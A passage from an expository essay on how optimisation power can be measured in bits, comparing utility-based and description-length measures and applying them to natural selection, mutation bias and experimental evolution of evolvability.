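An ordering of outcomes doesn't show how much better one is than another. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel thought that reaching the second best of three outcomes should count as more optimisation if it is almost as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst. They therefore looked for a measure based on a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how strongly an agent prefers it.

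Utilities have no natural zero or unit. In the standard theory, developed by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, an agent that chooses consistently between gambles acts as if it were maximising its expected utility. But if a utility function u describes the agent's choices, so does au + b for any positive a and any b, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. A measure of optimisation should therefore stay the same if we multiply the utilities by a positive number or add a constant.

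A simple version of their idea takes the share of baseline expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the actual one. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 9 and 10. The best outcome contributes 10/19 of the total, which gives 0.93 bits. If we add 100 to each utility, the best outcome's share becomes 110/319, which gives 1.54 bits, even though the preferences are the same.

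They therefore proposed measuring each utility from that of the worst outcome, u(w):

OP(x) = −log₂ [ Σ p(y)(u(y) − u(w)) / Σ p(y)(u(y) − u(w)) ],

where the upper sum covers the outcomes at least as good as x and the lower sum covers them all. Now rescaling and adding constants make no difference. But suppose that someone adds a fourth outcome to the list, a catastrophe with a utility of −1,000 that has no chance of happening. The score of the best outcome rises from 0.93 to 1.58 bits.

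MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel noticed this sensitivity and rejected the formula because of it, but they wrongly say that a terrible enough outcome can make the power arbitrarily low. Such an outcome moves the score towards Yudkowsky's original measure, which is also 1.58 bits here, because the differences between the real outcomes become negligible compared with their distance from the catastrophe. The formula also fails in the case that motivated it. The worst outcome adds nothing to either sum, so the second best of three outcomes scores 0 bits, whatever its utility.

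Unlike utility, fitness has a true zero, since an organism can leave no offspring, and its ratios are meaningful, since four offspring are twice as many as two. If p gives each type's share of a population, even the simple version has a clear meaning for fitness, as the share of the next generation whose parents were at least as fit as a given type.

### Making the world easier to describe

*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (John Wentworth, 2021) connects utilities to bits differently. Wentworth starts with codes that use short messages for common events and long ones for rare events, as Morse code uses a single dot for the letter E. In the most efficient code for a probability distribution q, a state x takes −log₂ q(x) bits to describe. He proposes that optimising a system means reducing the number of bits needed to describe it in some fixed code. For example, in a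 code designed for a world that probably contains a house, a finished house takes fewer bits to describe than a pile of lumber, so building the house shortens the description.

Any utility function over a finite set of states can be turned into such a code by setting

q(x) = 2ᵘ⁽ˣ⁾ / Z,

where Z is the sum of 2ᵘ⁽ʸ⁾ over all the states and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The length of the description of x is then

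−log₂ q(x) = log₂ Z − u(x).

Since Z is the same for every state, raising expected utility by one unit shortens the average description by one bit, so an agent that maximises expected utility would make the same choices as one that minimises average description length. In the comments, MacDermott points out that the neuroscientist Karl Friston uses the same construction in his theory of how agents act on their predictions.

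The equivalence holds, but MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel show that it does not give a useful measure in bits. If three states have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, moving from the worst to the best saves 2 bits. If we double the utilities, the preferences stay the same but the move saves 4 bits. Wentworth notes that the scale can be chosen freely. He also tells one commenter that his approach gives a meaningful sense in which changes are large or small, but this is true only once the scale is fixed.

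That commenter had also raised a problem with counting states. In a world with 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, a person might dislike a randomly chosen quarter of them and like the rest equally. Describing one of the states the person likes takes 99.58 bits, so fully satisfying this person narrows the possibilities by only 0.42 bits. Wentworth calls this a feature, because such a person is easy to please and demands little of other people. He is right if the measure is meant to show how demanding a goal is, but then it does not measure how much the person gains.

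### Six conditions and their consequence

In *Optimisation Measures*, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel changed their approach. Instead of trying one formula after another, they listed what a measure based on utilities should do:

- It should change continuously when the probabilities or utilities change.
- It should not change when someone multiplies all the utilities by a positive number.
- It should not change when someone adds a constant to them.
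- It should be zero if the action leaves expected utility at its baseline level.
- It should be higher for an action with higher expected utility.
- If someone tosses a coin to choose between two actions, the power should be the average of the two, and likewise for any other odds.

They then proved that a measure meets all six conditions only if it is the expected value of the original utility function, after rescaling and shifting so that the baseline averages zero. One example they give is

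OP = (expected utility with the action − baseline expected utility) / (u(x₁) − u(x₂)),

where x₁ and x₂ are two fixed outcomes, of which x₁ is the better. If the baseline is worth 5, the action is worth 8 and the two outcomes differ by 10, the power is 0.3.

This is an impossibility result only if we add a seventh, informal condition, that the measure should be interesting and not just repeat expected utility. The proof leaves room for a subtler choice of scale, and the paper calls the result moderately strong evidence that no measure will satisfy every condition.

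An uninteresting measure can still be useful. One commenter on their earlier post suggested measuring the improvement in utility in units of its standard deviation under the baseline. This is a rescaled expected utility of the kind the proof describes. Animal breeders have long used the same quantity, with a trait in place of utility, and it is the selection intensity in the formula that Nilsson and Pelger applied to the eye.

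Yudkowsky's measure fails three of the six conditions, including the requirement that higher expected utility should mean more power. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. One action guarantees the middle outcome, and another gives an even chance of the best or the worst. The guarantee has the higher expected utility (3 versus 2), but it scores lower on Yudkowsky's measure (0.58 bits versus an average of 0.79 for the gamble).

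Whether this is a fault depends on what the measure is for. A commenter asked why a menial job should count as more optimisation than getting away with an armed robbery just because the job pays better, when the robbery is harder. Altair argues that optimisation needs only an ordering, and that utilities are for agents that have to choose between uncertain prospects. An agent choosing between a 70 per cent chance of a small improvement and a 60 per cent chance of a large one needs more than a ranking. Natural selection involves no such choice, because it acts on reproduction that has already happened. Yudkowsky's use of a bare ordering is therefore a reasonable simplification for a process without foresight.

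Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up the condition about averages instead. His measure starts with the disturbance that an action causes, meaning how far it moves the probabilities of outcomes away from the baseline. The optimisation power is the smallest disturbance that would have produced an expected utility at least as high, so pointless side effects earn no credit. With the usual information-theoretic measure of the difference between two distributions, this is

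OP = min Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x) / p′(x)),

where p′ ranges over all distributions whose expected utility is at least that of the action. When expected utility falls, a similar formula gives a negative score.

Garrabrant's measure addresses an objection to Yudkowsky's. A commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads. It vaporises the coin, then builds a structure around a star to power its search for any sign that it was tricked. Yudkowsky's measure gives all this at most 1 bit, because the baseline probability of success was already a half. Garrabrant's gives 0.74 bits for raising the chance of success from a half to 90 per cent, 2.3 for raising it to 99 per cent and 5.6 for raising it to 99.99 per cent. The drawback is that a machine certain to succeed, such as one that always solves the eight-state puzzle, scores infinitely many bits.

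### Power and effort

None of these measures shows how much work a process did. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compares two tasks that each require a string of ten million binary digits. In the first, all the digits must be the same. Only two strings qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the string must be a sound file of a pleasant song. Far more strings qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, even though this task takes talent and a short program can do the first.

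Yudkowsky replies that the first task seems easy because a human sees the solution at once. It would be the harder of the two for a searcher that could only submit strings and learn whether they were right. He concludes that difficulty, unlike optimisation power, depends on the searcher. Another commenter proposes "power" for what an observer can see from the results and "effort" for how much work a particular search method takes.

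Physical work can also vary while the bits stay the same. The commenter who disputed Wentworth's use of state-counting imagines a wall of 100 cubby-holes in ten rows, and ten heavy rocks. Putting all the rocks in the top row picks out one arrangement in about 17 trillion, or 44 bits. Putting them all in the bottom row also gives 44 bits but takes much less work. Wentworth answers that energy matters because people could have used it elsewhere, so the difference would appear if the calculation covered the rest of the world. The commenter is not persuaded. The energy that turns one huge stone die to a chosen face could instead turn a thousand small ones, raising the number of bits from 2.6 to 2,585.

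The weasel program shows the difference between power and effort more clearly. If every string is equally likely under the baseline, random typing and cumulative selection both score 133 bits when they find the phrase, although random typing needs vastly more tries. A commenter on *Optimization* points out that if methods were judged by power alone, checking every possibility would be the best method for most problems.

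Some readers thought that the measure already accounts for the resources a system uses. In *How to measure optimisation power*, a 2012 discussion, one participant argues that an AI which spends all its time calculating will achieve little and so score badly. That is correct if there is a deadline, but two systems that both finish in time get the same score even if one used a thousand times as much energy. A commenter on LessWrong's 2012 rerun of Yudkowsky's essay proposed measuring bits per second instead. Someone replied that this would make a desk calculator intelligent if it ran a billion times faster.

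Yudkowsky suggests dividing optimisation power by the resources used, and he defines intelligence as efficient optimisation. A single ratio can mislead, because the effort needed to gain an extra bit usually changes as the search goes on. Random sampling needs about twice as many tries for each further bit, so its ratio of bits to tries falls steadily. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, handles a similar problem by treating a model's score on a task as a function of the money, time or tokens (small units of text) used. The same kind of curve could show how many bits a search has gained at each level of effort.

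Yudkowsky calls evolution stupid by human standards because engineers use vastly less time and material than an ecosystem of millions of species. This is a judgement about efficiency. Evolution's total optimisation could still amount to a very large number of bits, because even a wasteful process can achieve a lot over billions of years.

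## How much has natural selection achieved, in bits?

Whether natural selection has achieved many bits of optimisation depends on what would have happened without it. Population geneticists can calculate how likely a result would be under drift alone and compare that with how likely it is under selection.

### One mutation against drift

In a population of 10,000 animals, each with two copies of every gene, a new mutation starts out in one of 20,000 copies. If it has no effect on fitness, its chance of fixation (becoming universal) is 1 in 20,000, the same as any other copy's.

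Suppose that one copy of the mutation raises fitness by 1 per cent and two copies raise it by 2 per cent. By a standard approximation, the chance of fixation is about twice the advantage of a single copy, or 2 per cent. This is about 400 times what it would be without selection, which corresponds to about 8.6 bits (log₂ 400).

This calculation assumes random mating, a constant population size, a constant advantage and no interference from other genes. It also assumes that offspring numbers vary no more than they would under a Poisson distribution. If a few animals do most of the breeding, so that drift is twice as strong, the mutation's chance of spreading through the whole population falls to about 1 per cent and the figure falls to 7.6 bits.

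The 8.6 bits compare the probability of fixation with and without the mutation's advantage, as active information does. The mutation's optimisation power is instead log₂ 20,000, or 14.3 bits, however large its advantage was, because fixation is the best outcome here. The 5.6-bit difference between the two figures was luck, because even with its advantage the mutation had only one chance in 50 of reaching fixation.

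A fair account also has to include the beneficial mutations that disappear. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, average over both fates. If ψ is the chance of fixation with selection and φ is the chance under drift, the information is

D = ψ log₂(ψ/φ) + (1 − ψ) log₂((1 − ψ)/(1 − φ)).

With ψ = 0.02 and φ = 1/20,000, D is about 0.14 bits. On this measure, selection contributes one bit for about every seven such mutations, most of which will be lost.

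### Why the bits do not add up

Specifying one letter of DNA should take no more than 2 bits, since there are only four letters. Yet a mutation that changes a single letter scores 8.6 bits when it becomes fixed, and the same mutation would score 12 bits in a population of 100,000 animals. It therefore seems questionable to add up a thousand fixations at 8.6 bits each and get 8,600 bits.

The figures differ because they use different baselines. The 8.6 bits describe the fate of one new copy. Over a much longer time, mutation repeatedly brings every letter to a given position. If all mutations are equally common, drift alone leaves each letter there about a quarter of the time, so selection can contribute at most 2 bits by keeping one letter there. If the climate favours one letter, then another, then the first again, each fixation counts as 8.6 bits, even though the genome ends up the same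 as it started.

Genes also interfere with one another. When two beneficial mutations arise in different members of an asexual population, their descendants compete, and usually only one mutation can spread to the whole population. Sex can combine the two, but genes that lie close together on a chromosome still tend to be inherited together, which is called linkage. The effect of one gene may also depend on which others are present, which is called epistasis. Hledík and colleagues find that information is approximately additive across genes only without linkage or epistasis.

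Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, show that a simple count can be badly wrong. The usual shortcut assigns 2 bits to each position in the genome where a change would be harmful. The human genome takes about 700 megabytes to store, and at least 7 per cent of it is under this kind of selection, so the shortcut gives at least 49 megabytes, or the text of about 80 books.

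They test the shortcut on a model in which the effect of every position depends on every other, starting from a random genome of 5 million letters. Beneficial mutations spread one after another until no single change would help, which takes only about ln(3 × 5,000,000 − 1) ≈ 17 mutations. Every position is then under selection, because any change would lower fitness, so the shortcut gives 10 million bits, at two bits per position. Yet only about one letter in 300,000 differs from the starting genome. The example shows that counting positions cannot establish the figure of 49 megabytes for humans. It does not show that the figure is wildly wrong, because real genes interact much less than the positions in this model.

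### Finding selection in real genomes

Differences between the genomes of two species are not in themselves evidence of selection. Kimura (1991) argues in *The neutral theory of molecular evolution* that the overwhelming majority of evolutionary changes in molecules are mutations that have no effect on fitness and were fixed by drift. To detect selection, biologists have to find changes that drift does not explain.

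The geneticists John McDonald and Martin Kreitman published a widely used test in 1991. It compares silent mutations, which leave a gene's protein unchanged, with mutations that alter the protein. Suppose that a biologist sequences one gene in many animals from two related species and finds the following:

| | Silent | Protein-changing |
|---|---|---|
| Positions that vary within a species | 40 | 10 |
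| Fixed differences between the species | 20 | 15 |

If all these mutations were neutral, the two rows should have the same proportions. There is one protein-changing variant for every four silent ones within a species, so the 20 silent differences between species should come with about five protein-changing ones. The biologist finds 15. Chance would produce a mismatch this large less than 5 per cent of the time.

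Selection would explain the extra ten. A successful beneficial mutation spreads quickly, so biologists seldom see it varying within a species, but it remains afterwards as a difference between species. On this reading, selection drove about two thirds of the protein changes. That estimate may be too low, because slightly harmful mutations can linger within a species without becoming fixed. It may be too high if the population was much smaller in the past, because drift may then have fixed harmful mutations that selection would remove now. The test estimates the number of changes, and converting that number into bits would require knowing the chance that selection gave each one.

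### What it costs to replace a gene

Selection works through differences in survival and reproduction, which limits how fast it can act. In 1957 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated how many deaths it takes to replace one version of a gene with another. The simplest case is an asexual population in which a new type A starts at a share p₀, and selection kills a fraction s of the other animals in each generation. When A's share is p, the deaths amount to s(1 − p) of the population, and A's share grows by about sp(1 − p). The deaths per unit of growth are therefore 1/p. Adding them up from p₀ to 1 gives

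total deaths ≈ ln(1/p₀) × population size.

The total number of deaths doesn't depend on the strength of selection, because weaker selection kills fewer animals in each generation but takes proportionally longer. If A starts at a frequency of one in 20,000, total deaths are about ten times the population. For animals with two copies of each gene, Haldane thought that 30 times was typical. If a species can survive losing 10 per cent of its members to this process in each generation, it can replace one gene every 300 generations.

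Haldane's figure may be too pessimistic. Kimura and Crow, in *Natural selection and gene substitution*, report the mathematician William Feller's point that selection may require far fewer deaths than Haldane calculated, because he neglected how selection changes the population. Many of the deaths might also have happened anyway. If crowding kills nine out of ten young fish, selection can affect which ones survive without causing more deaths.

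Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, turned the cost into a rate of information gain. He defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that a genetic constitution would occur by chance. Under drift, type A would take over with probability p₀, so if selection makes its success certain, the gain is log₂(1/p₀) bits. The cost is ln(1/p₀), so each unit of cost corresponds to 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits. Using a separate argument about the best mutation rate, Kimura estimated a species' cost at 0.199 per generation, which gives about 0.29 bits. He estimated that higher animals had gained around 100 million bits since the Cambrian period began 500 million years ago, which would take about 350 million generations at this rate.

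### Does sex raise the speed limit?

In 1995 Robert Worden derived a similar limit from the number of offspring, which he restates in Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*. If each mating pair has N offspring on average, a species can gain at most about

log₂(N/2) bits per generation

over the long run. A pair with four offspring gives 1 bit, and a pair with 16 gives 3. Worden counts only information that is visible in a species' traits. A species in which everyone has blue eyes has one bit more than a species with equal numbers of blue and brown eyes. He allows for short bursts above the limit. If moles lost their eyes because a single gene switched off their development, and the rest of the instructions survived, descendants living in the light could regain eyes within a few generations.

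The physicist David MacKay reached a very different result in 1999. In his model, each animal has a genome of G bits, each either good or bad, and its fitness is the number of good bits. Every generation, the population doubles and the less fit half dies. The population gains up to about 1 bit per generation with mutation alone, but can gain on the order of √G bits per generation with recombination, the shuffling of parents' genes in sexual reproduction.

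Suppose G is 10,000 and the bits start at random. The animals have 5,000 good bits on average, with a standard deviation of 50. The fitter half averages about 40 more good bits than the whole population, and the half that dies averages about 40 fewer. An asexual population could make the same gain in the first generation, but it would then run short of variation as the best genomes took over. In a sexual population, recombination keeps producing new combinations, some better than either parent's, so the rapid gains continue.

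Worden objects that MacKay counted good bits without properly defining information. Good bits and optimisation power do differ at the start. A random genome has about a 21 per cent chance of being at least 40 good bits above the average, so a gain of 40 good bits is worth only 2.2 bits of optimisation power. But the objection matters less over the whole process. If chance eliminates no good bits, all 10,000 are good after a few hundred generations, and a genome that good would take 10,000 bits to specify, so the average is still tens of bits per generation.

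Worden's other objection is that the effects of genes do not simply add up. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell fails if any one enzyme fails, so he argues that fitness is more like a product than a sum. MacKay's result can still hold if fitness is a product. If every good bit multiplies fitness by 1.01, the animals with the most good bits are still the fittest, and selection keeps the same half. Worden's stronger points are that many parts of an eye or brain have to fit together, and that evolution needs many generations to discover a good gene before recombination can spread it. MacKay's rate is possible when a population already contains many useful variants with roughly independent effects, but his result does not show how often populations meet that condition.

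### Twenty-five megabytes

In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky (2007) used a limit on the speed of selection to suggest a limit on the total. He started from Worden's kind of speed limit and put selection among mammals at roughly 1 bit per generation. He then used the "one mutation, one death" principle, that it takes about one death to remove each new harmful mutation. A very harmful mutation kills its first carrier, while one that carries a 0.01 per cent risk of death may spread to 10,000 animals before it kills any of them.

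Mammals miscopy about one DNA letter in 100 million per generation. Yudkowsky concluded that selection could protect at most about 100 million meaningful letters from decay, which is 25 megabytes at 2 bits per letter. He expected nearly all the DNA that looked like junk to be junk.

In the comments, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that the argument conflated two senses of information. He imagined software that fills up with random bits, of which someone may correct only K. The corrections supply K bits, but far more than K may end up doing something useful. Yudkowsky accepted that a genome could contain more meaningful DNA than the information selection had supplied, since a whole gene may be copied and the copy may then acquire a new function. But he replied that every meaningful letter, wherever it came from, still needed protection from copying errors.

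His simulation did not give the result he expected. When Wei Dai, another participant, rewrote it, the amount of information that selection could support scaled as the inverse square of the mutation rate. This is probably because one death can remove many mutations. If animals carry M harmful mutations on average, and sex shuffles them freely, the standard deviation of the number per animal is about √M. Removing the worse half of the population therefore lowers the average by about 0.8√M. With an error rate of μ per letter, selection could support a genome of around 1/μ² letters instead of 1/μ. For mammals that is about 10¹⁶ letters, far more than any mammal has.

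This larger figure is no more realistic, because it assumes that selection always removes exactly the worse half. Yudkowsky withdrew the 25-megabyte calculation but kept the claim that species gain about one bit per generation, which he thought fitted the observed pace of evolution. The 7 per cent of the human genome that Peck and Waxman cite would be about 210 million letters, twice his limit.

### A limit that depends on population size

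Hledík and colleagues explain why the earlier limits disagree. They measure the cost of selection, C, by how much relative fitness varies. If x is the share of each genotype and w is its fitness divided by the population's average, then

C = Σ x w log₂ w.

They prove that a population of N organisms can gain at most N × C bits of information per generation if it reproduces asexually, or 2N × C if it reproduces sexually and selection acts on both parents. In the earlier asexual population of 10,000, half type A and half type B, with a 2 per cent advantage for A, C is about 0.00007, so the limit is about 0.7 bits per generation.

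This limit is N times higher than those of Kimura and Worden, who left out drift. A population can come close to it only if selection on each gene is weak. If selection is so strong that only carriers of a new mutation can breed, the mutation takes over in one generation, but the gain is only 1 bit per unit of cost. Much of the cost of strong selection comes from making a mutation spread faster, which adds no information if the mutation would have spread anyway.

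Weak selection can also maintain a lot of information. In one of their simulations, each of 40 organisms had 1,000 genes. Each gene had a good and a bad version, and each good version raised fitness by 1 per cent. Once the population had settled down, selection maintained 88 bits, or about 0.09 bits per gene. The frequencies of any single gene's versions looked almost the same as they would under drift, but the total number of good versions was far outside the range expected under drift, so a biologist who examined one gene at a time could miss most of the effect of selection. Without recombination, the population maintained less information for the same amount of selection.

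For humans, Hledík and colleagues calculate that selection could in theory fill 10 per cent of the genome with information in about a million generations, or 600 bits per generation. They think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains. Even after the gains stop, selection has to keep removing new harmful mutations. They say more work is needed to determine how much information a real organism's genome contains.

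### Functional information

The biologist Jack Szostak and the mineralogist Robert Hazen developed a measure that does not depend on population genetics. If F(E) is the fraction of all possible configurations that perform some function at least as well as level E, the functional information is

I(E) = −log₂ F(E).

If one in a trillion random RNA molecules binds a certain chemical at least as tightly as a given molecule does, that molecule has about 40 bits of functional information. Functional information is optimisation power measured against a baseline in which every configuration is equally likely. It therefore gives the same 133 bits for the *Hamlet* phrase in Dawkins's program and, like optimisation power, does not depend on how a molecule arose.

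Functional information also depends on which function is chosen. In a cavefish lineage, functional information for seeing falls as the eyes degenerate, while functional information for surviving in a cave may rise. In 2023 Hazen, Michael Wong and colleagues proposed as a law of nature that the functional information of a system increases if many of its configurations undergo selection for one or more functions. They meant the law to cover minerals and stars as well as living things. Critics object that nobody can calculate functional information for anything as complicated as a cell, which makes the law very hard to test. The law also comes close to being true by definition if "selection for a function" means that configurations which perform the function better become more common. If the phrase means only that the function affects survival, the law can fail, because mutation can still destroy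 the function faster than selection preserves it.

### Different quantities in the same unit

| Measure | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Log ratio for one mutation | How much likelier fixation is with selection than under drift | 8.6 bits |
| Divergence from drift (Hledík and colleagues) | How far selection shifts the probabilities of all outcomes | 0.14 bits for the same mutation |
| Accumulated information (Kimura) | The improbability, by chance, of the gene replacements since the Cambrian | 100 million bits |
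| Information in traits (Worden) | How far a species' visible traits have narrowed | At most 1 bit per generation with four offspring per pair |
| Good bits (MacKay) | Genome positions in their better state | About 40 in the first generation, for 10,000 positions |
| Selected positions | Positions where a change would be harmful, at 2 bits each | About 390 million bits for humans |
| Functional information | How rare it is to perform a function at least this well | 40 bits for the RNA molecule |

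Kimura's 100 million bits, Yudkowsky's ceiling of 200 million and the 390 million from counting positions measure different quantities, although they are surprisingly close. Kimura's total goes up whenever selection replaces a gene, even if the replacement only reverses an earlier one. The count of selected positions includes genes that animals inherited from before the Cambrian, and it can stay the same through millions of years of adaptation.

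## Are mutations ever directed, and can selection imitate foresight?

Estimates of what selection has achieved usually compare it with a baseline of mutation and drift, and attribute the whole difference to selection. This is justified only if mutation is blind, meaning that mutations don't tend to occur because they would be useful. Otherwise, some of the difference would be due to mutation.

Suppose a cell undergoes u mutations on average, and a fraction f of them would be useful to it. The expected number of useful mutations is then u × f. A rise in u produces more mutations, each as likely to be useful as before, while a rise in f makes each mutation more likely to be useful. Biologists have reported both, and some have claimed that f rises for whatever the organism needs at the time.

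### Resistance before the virus arrives

When a virus attacks a flask of bacteria, the cloudy liquid clears within hours because the cells burst. Later it often turns cloudy again, because a few cells were resistant and their descendants have multiplied. In the early 1940s biologists disagreed about how these cells became resistant. Some thought that contact with the virus made them resistant and that they passed this resistance on to their descendants. Others thought that they were mutants that were already resistant before the virus arrived. Nobody could check directly, because the only way to identify a resistant cell was to expose it to the virus.

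Luria and Delbrück (1943), in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, solved this problem by comparing many separate cultures of *E. coli*. They started each culture with at most a few hundred cells, let it grow to many millions, spread the bacteria on plates covered with virus, and counted the resistant colonies.

If contact causes resistance, every cell has the same small chance of surviving, so the number of survivors per culture should follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. If resistance arises by mutation during growth, the number depends on when the mutation happens. A mutant that appears ten divisions before the test leaves 1,024 (2¹⁰) resistant descendants, while one that appears at the last division leaves only itself. Most cultures should therefore contain few resistant cells, but an occasional one should contain a great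 many. Luria and Delbrück compared this to a slot machine, which usually pays little and sometimes pays a jackpot.

Ten samples from a single culture gave a mean of 16.7 resistant colonies and a variance of 15, so the counting method was reliable. Samples from 20 separate cultures gave a mean of 11.35 and a variance of 694. Eleven of the 20 had no resistant colonies, and one had 107. The variance is too large to be explained by contact with the virus causing resistance, but it can be explained by mutations arising early in some cultures and late in others.

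The cultures with no resistant cells also show how rare the mutation is. In another experiment, 29 of 87 cultures had none. If cultures average m mutations each, a fraction e⁻ᵐ of them should have no mutations, so m is about 1.1. Each culture had grown to 240 million bacteria, which implies about three mutations to resistance per billion cell divisions.

Luria and Delbrück claimed to have proved that mutation was independent of the virus only "in our case", and said it remained to be seen whether this was a general rule. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, add that another strain of bacteria might have given results harder to interpret, because biologists have since discovered other ways bacteria resist viruses.

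One of these, CRISPR, is a real exception to blind variation. A bacterium with a CRISPR system can copy a short piece of an attacking virus's DNA into its own genome. The cell and its descendants then use the copy to recognise that virus and destroy its DNA. Explore Biology's *Mutations relentless drivers of evolution and disease* calls this Lamarckian, after the older theory that organisms pass on changes they acquire during their lives. The new piece of DNA is there because of the virus and is useful against it, so f is higher for the change that the cell needs. But the cell does not have to predict anything, because it copies the DNA from a virus that has already arrived.

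### Mutations that seem to arrive when needed

A virus kills a sensitive cell too quickly for it to respond by mutating, but a starving cell may survive for days. In 1988 John Cairns and colleagues reported on *E. coli* that could not digest lactose and had no other food. Mutants that could digest lactose kept appearing long after the experiment began. *Effect of Non-Lethal Selection on Spontaneous Revertants of Frameshift Mutations* describes the claim that only the mutations under selection seemed to appear. This suggested that the bacteria were producing useful mutations when they needed them.

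Most later research used a strain whose lactose gene was out of its reading frame. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so adding or removing one letter garbles everything after it. The gene still worked very slightly, and a second mutation could repair it. *Adaptive Amplification and Point Mutation Are Independent Mechanisms* (Hastings, Slack and colleagues, 2004) describes two kinds of bacteria that escaped starvation. In some, a mutation had repaired the reading frame. Others had more than 20 copies of the faulty gene, which together worked well enough to feed the cell.

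Biologists proposed two main explanations for the repaired genes. One is that starvation raises the mutation rate, and the other is that cells with extra copies of the faulty gene can grow slowly, producing many more copies that a mutation could repair. Suppose each copy has a one in 100 million chance of mutating back in each generation. A small colony of 100,000 cells with 20 copies each contains two million copies, so the chance that at least one mutates back is about 2 per cent per generation. An experimenter who did not know about the extra copies would think the mutation rate had risen sharply in the gene that needed repair.

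*Death and population dynamics affect mutation rate estimates and evolvability under stress* states that, under either explanation, mutations occur independently of their effect on fitness. *In Times of Stress, Mutate Early and Often* (2004) notes that many mutations in these experiments were not useful. These are easy to miss because the cells that carry them do not grow into colonies on lactose. Biologists still disagree about how much slow growth and higher mutation rates each contribute, but neither requires directed mutations.

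Luria and Delbrück's test has since contradicted a similar claim about another bacterium, *Acinetobacter baylyi*. The number of mutants varied widely between cultures, and *Gene amplification mutations originate prior to selective stress in Acinetobacter baylyi* concludes from this variation and the results of two other methods that the mutants arose before the bacteria were under stress.

*What is mutation?* draws a stronger conclusion from the research on starvation: cells regulate mutation, and this may be the rule from bacteria to humans. If that is right, mutation is not random with respect to time. A stressed cell is badly suited to its surroundings, so a change is more likely to help it than to help a thriving cell. But raising the mutation rate u at a good moment does not raise the chance that the next mutation will be the one the cell needs.

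### Fewer mutations where they would do most harm

Mutation rates also differ between parts of a genome. In *Mutation bias reflects natural selection in Arabidopsis thaliana*, Monroe, Srikant and colleagues (2022) studied a small weed that geneticists often use. They used plants from lines bred from a single randomly chosen seed in each generation, because this gives selection little chance to remove mutations. Mutations were 58 per cent less frequent inside genes than in the DNA nearby, and 37 per cent less frequent in essential genes.

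Monroe and colleagues attributed the difference to a chemical tag on the proteins that DNA winds around. The tag is common in genes, especially essential ones, and they suggested that it attracts repair enzymes. The benefit of protecting a single gene is too small for selection to reliably overcome drift, but selection could favour a repair system that responds to a tag on many important genes at once.

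*Re-evaluating evidence for adaptive mutation rate variation* (Wang, Ho and colleagues, 2023) applied standard checks to 4,322 of the mutations that Monroe and colleagues had reported, and only 160 passed. More than half of the rest were near long runs of the letters A or T, where sequencing machines often misread a letter. Essential genes did not have a lower mutation rate in the filtered data. Monroe and colleagues had also relied on a shortage of rare variants inside the genes of wild plants. *Population Genetic Considerations Regarding Evidence for Biased Mutation Rates in Arabidopsis thaliana* (Charlesworth and Jensen, 2022) showed that selection against harmful mutations could in principle explain this shortage without any difference in mutation rates.

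Monroe, Murray and colleagues (2023) replied that they had overlooked some errors, including counting some sequencing data twice. They then pooled more than 10,000 inherited mutations from several studies and again found fewer inside genes and in essential genes. The reduction inside genes disappeared in plants that lacked a particular repair protein. This is their strongest evidence, because a sequencing machine should make the same mistakes whether or not a plant has that protein. The original list of mutations was unreliable, but the case for better repair inside genes no longer depends on it.

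Repair reduces the number of mutations in a gene without making the remaining ones more likely to be useful. Monroe and colleagues' comparison of the bias to a loaded die, which shows low numbers less often and high numbers more often, is therefore misleading. Suppose an important gene would otherwise undergo 100 mutations, of which 99 are harmful and one is useful. Halving its mutation rate prevents about 50 harmful mutations but also has an even chance of preventing the useful one. On average the plant benefits. But the same genes get the same protection in a drought and in a flood, even if a mutation in one of them is what would help the plant most that year. The bias can therefore be useful on average without any prediction of what the plant needs now.

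### Bacteria that had to keep changing

A genome might also make one particular kind of useful change more likely. Biologists call the ability to produce heritable, adaptive variation evolvability. Wagner (2022) wrote that people had speculated for decades about whether selection could favour evolvability, but had little experimental evidence.

Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025), in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, supplied some. They used the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which can evolve into two forms in a tube of still liquid. One makes cellulose and forms a mat at the surface. The other makes no cellulose and colonises the mat. The researchers forced lineages to alternate between them:

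1. They grew a mat-forming strain for six days and looked for mutants that had stopped making cellulose.
2. They grew one such mutant for three days and looked for mutants that had started again.
3. If a lineage did not produce the required form in time, they discarded it and replaced it with a copy of a surviving lineage, chosen at random.
4. They repeated the cycle.

They ran four groups of eight lineages. One group died out at the 48th change of form. In two others, the successful lineages carried damaged DNA-repair genes, and their mutation rates across the whole genome were 300 and 350 times higher, which means a higher u in the earlier formula.

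The remaining group went through 80 changes of form, and many of the later ones involved a gene that stops cellulose production when it works. This gene contains the seven-letter sequence GGTGCCC near its start. When a cell copies its DNA, it can accidentally add or remove a repeat of this sequence. Because cells read genes three letters at a time, the gene works only if the number of extra repeats is a multiple of three. A lineage could therefore switch form by gaining or losing repeats.

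Slips are more likely when there are more repeats. With one extra repeat, the rate of these mutations was about 450 times the ancestor's, and with five it was more than 10,000 times, but the mutation rate in the rest of the genome did not rise. As more lineages came to rely on the repeats, the share that died out at each change fell from 26 to 10 per cent. At those rates, a lineage's chance of surviving ten changes in a row rises from about 5 to 35 per cent.

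Before the repeats took over, a series of 24 mutations in and near the gene had switched it off and on again. Some of those that switched it on made the cell read the gene more often, eventually 30 times as often as the ancestor had. Heavy use of a gene makes copying slips more likely. Selection had favoured each mutation because it produced the form that did well in that tube at the time, but together they made the later repeats easier to evolve.

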